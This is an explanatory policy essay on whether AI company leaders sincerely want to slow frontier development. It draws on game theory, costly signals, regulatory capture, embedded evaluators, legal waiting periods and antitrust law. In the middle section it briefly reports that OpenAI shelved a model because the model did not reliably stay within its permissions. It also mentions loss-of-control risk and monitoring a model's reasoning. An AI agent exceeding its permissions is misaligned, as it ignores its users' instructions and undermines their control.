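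AI leaders also know more about each other's stated views now. Alberto notes that Hassabis, Altman and Musk all backed Amodei soon after his September essay. They may have been waiting for someone else to speak first. Suppose one leader will speak if nobody else has, a second if one other has, a third if two have and a fourth if three have. Then all four will speak. But if the first leader instead waits for one other to speak, none of them will, even though their wishes have hardly changed. Other explanations are possible. The Hugging Face attack might have changed all their minds at once, or they might have agreed with Amodei because it was good publicity.

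### Can a promise mean anything if it costs nothing?

Cheap talk is a statement that doesn't directly change anyone's payoffs or bind the speaker. In the assurance game, going fast is worth 3 to Vogel if her rival goes slow and 2 if it goes fast. Even if she plans to go fast, she gains by persuading her rival to slow down, so she would say "I will slow if you do" whatever her plan. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) and concluded that such an agreement gives neither player any information about what the other will do.

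Two other economists, Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would help anyway. If Vogel expects her rival to believe her, she does best by keeping her word, because slowing together is worth 4 to her and going fast alone only 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, going fast alone is worth 5, so she does best by breaking her word once her rival believes it.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona, who played ten rounds with changing partners. Before each round, one student in each pair could send a written note saying what she intended to do. In the version of the game that used Vogel's payoffs, rescaled, both players cooperated 84% of the time with notes and 21% of the time without them. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79% of the notes promised cooperation, but only about one in ten of those promises was true, and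 the students who received them mostly ignored them.

Earlier experiments also found that talk helps in assurance games, though by varying amounts. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues offered players a safe choice worth 800 points, or a risky one worth 1,000 if both players took it and nothing otherwise. In the later rounds, both took the risky choice 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one player could send a message and 90% when both could. But these players had little reason to lie, because a player who took the safe choice got 800 whatever the other did. When Clark, Kay and Sefton gave players a reason to lie, players promised the risky choice in 81% of messages but took it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages.

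Whether the message comes before or after the choice also matters. When Charness made senders choose before they wrote their notes, 82% of the notes still promised cooperation, but only 57% of those promises were true. Both players cooperated 38% of the time, compared with 88% when the note came first. A chief executive who calls for restraint after ordering the chips and scheduling the training run is more like a sender who has already chosen.

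These results offer some hope if AI companies really are in an assurance game, but rivals cannot see each other's payoffs. Vogel would make the same promise in a prisoner's dilemma, where her rival should not believe it. The students' notes were also more specific than most leaders' statements. The students wrote what they would do in that round, whereas "we need to pace the frontier" doesn't specify a date or a model.

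Players can also judge each other by their past actions. John Duffy and Nick Feltovich found in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* that talking and seeing past actions both made cooperation more likely, and that which worked better depended on the game.

### Signals that cost something

A costly signal is an act that someone without the claimed preference would lose too much by copying. A large sacrifice is not enough by itself. In the assurance game, Vogel's payoff rises from 2 to 4 if her rival believes her and both companies slow down. If she were in a prisoner's dilemma and meant to cheat, being believed would raise her payoff from 2 to 5. A cheat would therefore give up more than an honest leader to win her rival's trust, because she would gain 3 from it instead of 2.

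Giving up time can separate an honest leader from one who would cheat better than giving up money can. A leader who would cheat places a high value on being first, so losing a lead hurts her more. If a two-month delay did 1 unit of harm to an honest leader and 4 to a cheat, it could be worth accepting to gain a rival's trust for the honest leader but not for the cheat. But any benefit from looking careful makes the delay less of a sacrifice. A company might choose a delay because it brings in good recruits, pleases worried customers or wins favour with regulators, even if it doesn't care about the pace of development.

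### The case for disbelief

When a company warns that its product is dangerously powerful, it also advertises the product's power. The blog Tech Trenches describes such warnings as "the same song" since OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, and notes that they often come close to a launch or a share sale. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic filed confidentially to list its shares, and *When AI builds itself*, co-written by its co-founder Jack Clark, came out three days later. Amodei published his first pacing essay ten days before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and his second eleven days after its shares began trading. The blogger admits that he cannot prove anyone planned the timing.

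Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. By August 2026 he had left that job, and Fortune (2026) reported that he had repeated the charge on his podcast.

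Capture could work through fixed costs. If testing, evaluators and paperwork cost every frontier developer $200 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.3% of its revenue at its recent pace, while a challenger with revenue of $500 million would pay 40%. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argues that incumbents would write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He adds that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could halt it. China's state-run Global Times similarly called the September plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly.

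In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." In Karpf's view, every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, and the company could revise any part that got in its way. He thinks the industry's leaders should not design their own oversight, however good their intentions, and compares evaluators who depend on the companies to the accountants who failed to stop Enron's fraud.

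The critics also doubt Anthropic's delay of its training run because nobody outside the company can observe it. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original November date, and none will see the run start. Anthropic alone decides when its security work is good enough.

### How well does that case hold up?

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic had so many launches and financial events that autumn that almost anything Amodei published would have invited suspicion. It released models on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November, filed its S-1 on 26 October, and listed its shares on 19 November. Of the 91 days in September, October and November, 80 fell within eleven days of at least one of these events.

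Advertising could explain why a company would call its model too powerful to release, but it does not easily explain why Anthropic disclosed the training delay to investors as a risk before they bought any shares. Even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in an S-1 could bring legal trouble. Alberto thinks Amodei is mostly honest and points out that he was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it.

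Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman described Anthropic as "one of the good guys", but Fortune (2025) notes that his firm had invested in it. A better reply to Sacks is that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier, as Lawfare reports. That would protect most start-ups, but not a challenger about to catch up with Anthropic.

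A company trying to capture its regulator would also want a law that protected it from lawsuits and stricter rules. But in his November essay, Amodei wrote that obeying an AI law should not shield companies from liability, and that states should usually be free to set tougher rules than Congress does.

Karpf is right that a sincere leader can favour rules that happen to suit his company. But his claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is too strong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei in September proposing voluntary standards "in parallel with the regulatory route", because laws take time. In November he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

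A leader accused of seeking regulatory capture may still want a slower pace. An incumbent may gain from a rule that slows everyone down, and may want it both for that advantage and for the slower pace. A better test of what he wants is whether he would support a rule that hurt his own company more than its rivals.

### What have they given up?

Musk's entire public reply to the September essay was "Dario is right," which carried no risk for him. Altman also agreed, and he promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, which could embarrass the company or expose its secrets. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither man fully endorsed Amodei's plan.

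Anthropic has given up more. It lost part of its lead by withholding Mythos, and lost government business by refusing to drop its limits on military use. thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice because of outside pressure. The six-week training delay is the best evidence because the company gave up time, but a company that only pretended to want slower development might also accept six weeks if it expected rivals to wait longer in return.

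OpenAI also lost time when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. But the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, so a company that cared only about profit might have held it back too, because customers do not want to pay for an agent that ignores their instructions.

Postponing the share sale, as Karpf suggests, would have been a much costlier signal, since Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from it. But a leader who wants to slow down only if others do, and expects them to keep racing, has good reason to raise money. Going public is evidence against an unconditional preference for slowing, but Amodei has not claimed to have one.

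### What can outsiders verify?

Independent evaluators could confirm that a company had kept a promise if the company let them see enough. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. On 5 November it published its finding about how fast Anthropic was progressing, but according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some of that evidence may have been commercially sensitive, but readers have to trust METR's judgement without seeing it.

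Karpf doubts that evaluators can stay independent for long. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects that an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. Banks also have supervisors who work alongside their staff, but Karpf points out that banks admit them only because the law requires it. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

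Employee-like access could still make some delays easy to check. Before postponing a run, a company could tell its evaluators the planned date, then let them inspect its computing logs and publish what they found. A company that had waited would lose little by this. Amodei has suggested that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research under Anthropic's 14-day rule. But, as Tech Trenches points out, he mentions no log of which jobs use the new model. The missing log does not prove that Anthropic breaks its rule, but publishing one would take little effort and could answer much of the suspicion.

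### Would they want a pause that bound everyone?

The blogger Scott Alexander has asked AI leaders to say whether they would want a pause if it included everyone. His question removes the excuse that someone else would race ahead. A leader who says yes is claiming that lack of coordination stops him from pausing, while one who says no wants to keep building for other reasons, such as AI's benefits.

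thezvi wants Amodei to answer the question directly. Amodei came close to a yes in January 2026, when he told the World Economic Forum that he would prefer a joint pause. In November he rejected a pause, but thezvi thinks he was probably referring to one without China. The two remarks may then be compatible, though his objection about losing AI's benefits would remain.

Other people have answered plainly. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, wrote in *We're Not Ready*, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now". He was less sure about a pause that only some developers joined. Hassabis's "I think so" at the World Economic Forum was also close to a yes. In his November statement, Altman called continued progress imperative, which is closer to a no.

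A yes still wouldn't bind a leader, who could give it knowing that no such pause was likely. But it would be useful, because rivals, staff and reporters could quote it if governments ever offered an agreement. Leaders would also have to say how long they would pause and at what level of capability, since someone who rejects an indefinite pause today might welcome a year's pause before AI can build its successors on its own.

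### What have the companies asked lawmakers for?

Two California bills give some idea of what the companies would accept. SB 1047, from 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow written safety plans and be able to shut those models down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

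| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for a weaker bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
| Google | Opposed it | Did not endorse it |
| Meta | Opposed it | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step |
| xAI | Musk supported it | Did not endorse it |

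Neither bill limited the speed of development, so a company could support both and still race. Opposition is more revealing, because a company that rejects mild rules seems unlikely to welcome strict ones. But a company may also oppose a badly written bill, or oppose a state bill because it prefers one national law to fifty state laws.

OpenAI gave the second reason for opposing SB 1047, and Altman's testimony to the US Senate makes it less convincing. In May 2023 he recommended a federal agency to license the most powerful models. The next month, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". He was now rejecting, at the national level, something close to what he had requested in 2023. He may have changed his mind, and he had not yet asked for a slower pace,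 so this record does not contradict his 2026 statements. But it is a reason not to give those statements much weight until OpenAI supports a specific bill.

While California was debating SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a small advocacy group that backed the bill. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had demanded his private messages about the bill, and he accused the company of intimidation. OpenAI said it was trying to find out whether Musk, who was suing it, had funded its critics.

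Musk's support for SB 1047 is some of the best evidence for his sincerity, because the bill would have bound his own company, xAI. But it would also have bound OpenAI, his rival and opponent in court, so supporting it did not require him to accept a disadvantage.

### Where their political money goes

Leaders sometimes fund people who oppose the rules their companies support. In December 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for frontier developers. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that was campaigning against Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the state assembly. The group had announced more than $100 million in funding from Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. A year later, Brockman signed OpenAI's call for limits on how far AI may exceed human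 intelligence. He gave the money personally, so the donation is better evidence of his own preferences than of Altman's.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation is consistent with what Amodei says, but Anthropic could easily afford it, since it held more than 6,000 times that amount in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into political groups that support candidates friendly to the AI industry, which is consistent with Zuckerberg's view that the industry does not need to slow down.

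### Anthropic's two versions of a federal law

In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a congressional attempt to block state AI laws without passing a federal one. OpenAI had asked the White House that March to protect AI companies from state rules. But in October 2026, Politico reported on a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting in private. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have replaced state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said it would override parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

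The draft would also have made it hard to stop a dangerous model. Only the Commerce Department could have requested a halt, and only from a federal judge in Washington. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. In Amodei's November essay, by contrast, a government agency could block models without adequate safeguards, and the 60-to-90-day wait would bind every frontier company.

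Tech Trenches trusts the leaked draft more, because Anthropic wrote it for congressional staff and did not expect the public to read it. But companies often ask Congress for less than they want, because they think a modest bill is more likely to pass. Within days of the criticism, one of Anthropic's policy staff also said the company would change the section on state laws. The November essay may therefore reflect a real change of position, or only a response to bad publicity.

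Amodei's support for three bills to restrict China's access to advanced chips is harder to interpret. As he argues, if the bills slowed Chinese developers, American companies could wait longer without falling behind. But the bills would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors but not Anthropic, so a leader who only wanted to win would support them too.

The proposed speed limit is a better test because it would bind Anthropic, but according to Tech Trenches, the essay gives no bill text, sponsor or committee for it. Even a law might not constrain the company much. As thezvi notes, Anthropic wrote a separate safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic will give the government one document and work from another when it needs to. If Anthropic lobbies for a waiting period with penalties, and keeps doing so when Congress is close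 to passing one, it will be much harder to argue that its stated preference is insincere.

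## What would let leaders act on the preference?

Most professional ice hockey players in the 1960s played without helmets. In 1969 an opponent's stick gave Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins a brain injury, and *Newsweek* reported why players still didn't wear them. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) repeated their reasons in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. The Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. Many players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One admitted that playing without a helmet was foolish, but said he did it "because the other guys don't". If the league made them wear helmets, he added, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". A column in the Taipei Times (2005) says that players almost always favoured a helmet rule when they voted in secret.

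The National Hockey League began to require helmets in 1979, though it exempted players who already had contracts. The rule worked because it covered a player's opponents too, so he no longer had to worry that he alone would be at a disadvantage. Referees could see who was wearing a helmet, and the league could keep anyone who broke the rule off the ice. The rule also removed the embarrassment of wearing one. As Schelling points out, nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing a batting helmet that his league requires.

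Unlike hockey players, AI developers have no league with authority over all of them. Outsiders can't see a training run, and the companies have not agreed on what the equivalent of a helmet would be. A hockey player without a helmet mostly risks his own head, but an AI company also endangers the public, so the companies might vote for a weaker rule than the public needs.

Schelling separates agreements that people will keep once they expect others to keep them, as in an assurance game, from agreements that need enforcement, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In either game, a leader's investors, lenders or staff may still push her to go faster.

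### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators mainly reduce doubt about rivals. Amodei wants them to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished products. thezvi judges that they have so far had less access than the companies promised.

How much access evaluators have to a rival company could decide whether a slowdown happens. Ines Vogel, the invented chief executive, needs to be at least two-thirds sure that her rival will wait, but puts the chance at 60%. Suppose evaluators inside the rival would catch preparations for a secret training run four times out of five, and would never accuse an honest company. If they find nothing, her estimate rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 88%, and she waits. If they have less access and would catch only one secret run in five, finding nothing raises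 her estimate to only about 65%, and she races.

Evaluators therefore don't have to be perfect, but they have to see enough to catch most cheating. Written reports are a poor substitute for that access. thezvi likes the risk reports that companies have published so far, but cannot see how a law could specify a report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. An evaluator inside the company could compare the report with what its researchers were doing.

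Evaluators cannot impose the penalties needed to resolve a prisoner's dilemma, but they could relieve some of the pressure inside a company by confirming to investors why it postponed a model.

### Shared limits on capability

Evaluators also need a definite promise to check. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) calls promises like those in the companies' safety policies "if-then commitments". For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to delay it until customers could not easily get that help.

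Karnofsky suggests pairing each threshold with a very hard test. For example, a company might have its model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. This would be slow and expensive, but a company could first use cheaper tests to rule out models that were far below the threshold. With a shared threshold, every company would know when it had to stop and what it had to do before continuing.

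This approach works only for dangers that someone has thought to test for. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants a limit that would also cover unexpected abilities. Companies would agree not to pass a certain level, measured by perplexity and other metrics, until they reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects models to gain new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, but OpenAI does not know what those abilities will be and may not be testing for them.

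That range is not the proposed limit (Exame, *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*, 2026). Pachocki has not said what the first limit should be or when it should start (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*).

Pachocki concedes that the measure has several weaknesses, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Companies' data differ, a perplexity score does not translate directly into the tasks a model can do, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Models that reason step by step also become more capable without their perplexity falling.

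A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's perplexity scores changed little between those models, which came almost three years apart. The models still improved enormously, almost entirely through reasoning and later stages of training. A perplexity limit does have an advantage over a limit on computing power, which would miss gains from getting more out of the same chips. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, argues that AI is speeding up research largely through such gains.

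A shared limit would remove doubt about what rivals mean when they promise to slow down, but a company could still gain by secretly crossing it. Companies might also wait just below the limit, buying chips and planning the next run, then race as soon as the group raised it. Publishing scores would make cheating harder, but would also show rivals how far ahead a company was. Pachocki accepted that drawback for OpenAI. The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to his plan.

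### A legal waiting period

Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). An agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

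The wait would reduce the gain from going fast alone, because a company that built a better model first could not use it immediately to extend its lead. How much it would slow progress depends on how much of the research AI does. Suppose AI does all of it, and research speeds up in proportion to the capability of the model in use. Capability grows at a rate *a* without a wait. With a wait of T months, researchers always work with a model from T months earlier, so capability grows at a lower rate *g*, where

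g = a × e^(−gT)

The rule would cut growth by a larger share when progress is faster. If capability would otherwise double every four months, a three-month wait stretches the doubling time to about 5.7 months and cuts the rate of growth by 30%. If it would otherwise double every month, the wait stretches that to about 2.4 months and cuts the rate by 58%. While people still do much of the research, the rule would slow companies by less than these figures, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does.

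A legally required wait would also help a leader whose investors or staff opposed a voluntary one, since she could tell them that the company had no choice and that rivals faced the same delay. It would not, however, cancel her chip contracts.

Enforcing the wait would be hard without evaluators, because outsiders cannot see which model a company's researchers are using. A company might delay declaring a model finished and use an early version in the meantime. Lawmakers would have to specify when the wait begins and, as with Anthropic's own rule, who decides which research is exempt.

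Amodei's requests now cover the development of models as well as their release. In June, he asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for mandatory outside tests of the largest models, like aircraft safety checks, and for government power to block a release. That plan would do little about a company that kept a powerful model private and used it to build a stronger one. By November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he also wanted companies to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, and to meet safety thresholds before going further.

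### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

A leader who is afraid to wait alone could sign a pledge that takes effect only when enough rivals have signed. Suppose Vogel is in the five-company assurance game and the pledge needs all five signatures. Signing early doesn't put her behind, because she can keep racing until the last company signs. If all five keep the pledge, she gets a payoff of 4 instead of 2. She no longer has to guess whether her rivals will sign, but she still has to trust them to keep the pledge.

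The pledge should take effect once the signers would be better off slowing down even if everyone else kept racing. Schelling gives two examples of how large such a group must be. If enough whaling ships hunt without limit, the rest gain nothing by holding back, however many they are. But a few shipowners can gain by paying for a lighthouse, even if others use it for free. An AI slowdown is like the whaling case if one racing company can create the whole danger, and like the lighthouse case if each company that slows makes disaster less likely.

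An agreement that needs too many signatures may never take effect. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed ratification by only 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of consumption, and it took effect in 1989. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries and has still not taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. A pledge that needs every frontier company to sign would give Meta a veto, and Zuckerberg has implied that the industry does not need to slow down.

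Even with enough signatures, a pledge doesn't resolve investors' objections to it. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, the pledge also needs penalties for breaking it.

### What competition law forbids

A pledge between rivals to slow AI development might be illegal. The US Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, regardless of their benefits. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. The government can bring criminal charges, and customers who sue and win collect three times their losses.

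Nobody knows how a court would treat an agreement to postpone training runs, but one old case is discouraging. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies would be delaying something dangerous rather than something protective, but they too would be agreeing not to compete on new technology.

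In the second case, an association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. It ruled that companies cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that they should take such arguments to Congress. An AI company that defended a joint slowdown by saying that racing was dangerous would have much the same problem. It might do better to argue that a safety standard helps competition because customers will not buy AI they cannot trust.

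Each company may decide by itself to slow down, as Anthropic did. Competitors can generally publish safety research, develop common tests and lobby together, even for a law that would restrict competition. They take a much greater legal risk if they agree on when to start training or how capable the next models may be. Even a public offer can lead to legal action. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to invite its only rival to stop a price war, and Valassis settled. A leader who publicly offers to delay a product if a named rival does the same might face a similar accusation, though the Valassis case was about prices.

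Independent evaluators could reduce this risk. Rivals that exchange their training schedules give each other information they could use to avoid competing. An evaluator could instead tell them only whether each company had kept to a lawful limit.

A law that ordered every company to wait would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement with each other. Congress could also exempt agreements on safety and pace while keeping the ban on fixing prices. The Defense Production Act already lets federal officials sponsor agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power for medical supplies in 2020. But to use it for a slowdown, the administration would have to want one and show that it served national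 defence.

Informal government encouragement would not be enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies despite their argument that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to raise petrol prices. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not plan to challenge an agreement, but customers could still sue.

### How governments have responded

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

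The auditors might help companies trust each other, but the accord does not limit how fast they develop AI or exempt them from competition law. Amodei says it supports steps similar to embedded evaluators. According to thezvi, Altman thinks a discussion of perplexity could help the companies develop the safety standards they agreed to in the accord.

Trump has not supported going further. On the day he signed the accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. A few days earlier, he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. So he is unlikely to sponsor a slowdown agreement under the Defense Production Act.

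China's government agreed to talk about AI but not to slow its development. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, Axios and Reuters reported. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune. The incident channel could keep one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack. But it gives neither government a way to check how fast the other's companies are training models, so it removes little of the doubt that keeps them racing. The state-run Global Times was hostile to Amodei's September plan, which suggests that Beijing might object to a proposal that came with tighter export controls.

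The US Congress has bills that would slow China's AI development and one that would ban the most powerful AI. Amodei supports the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, which he says would tighten controls on chips and the equipment for making them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Casar thinks slowing down is not enough, and Common Dreams reports that some AI safety experts agree. Amodei's waiting period falls between these positions but is not yet a bill.

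Democrats made large gains in the November midterm elections, and some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy, according to The Straits Times. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Trump could also veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

### What a slowdown could cost

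A joint slowdown could turn the largest companies into a legal cartel, even if they never sought regulatory capture. If every frontier company stopped at the same level of capability, customers would have less reason to switch, and the companies might raise prices. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by letting companies coordinate only on training and safety, under public supervision.

A cap on capability would give smaller developers time to catch up with the leaders, whereas a cap on everyone's rate of improvement could keep them behind. Amodei's June proposal would spare most small companies the fixed costs of testing, because it requires tests only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. But lawmakers would need to lower that amount as training became more efficient.

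Critics also fear the officials who would enforce the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder, accused Amodei of ignoring this problem, and he has a point about the November essay. In June, however, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model only over four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. He also called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Those protections would need careful drafting, since a president could otherwise delay one company's model to help another's.

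People could also die waiting for benefits that faster AI development would have brought. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI will eventually prevent a million deaths a year, a slowdown that delays this by three months would result in about 250,000 more deaths.

A slowdown might also save lives by making a catastrophe less likely. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.003 percentage points would save about 250,000 lives on average. So anyone who thinks a three-month delay would make AI even slightly safer can support it despite the deaths it would cause. Someone who thinks that companies would waste the time, or that AI poses no such danger, will expect the delay to cause deaths without preventing any.

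Companies that slow down could also lose their lead to those that do not. Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to Amodei's plan, notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google could gain from a voluntary agreement it did not join, but a US law would bind Google too.

No US law would bind developers in China. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so losing three months would use up a quarter to half of that lead. He would protect it by restricting chip exports, blocking China's remote access to data centres, guarding model weights, and cracking down on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei estimates and that there are ways to manage the risk. If Congress slowed American companies before tightening the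 controls, China could catch up in the meantime.
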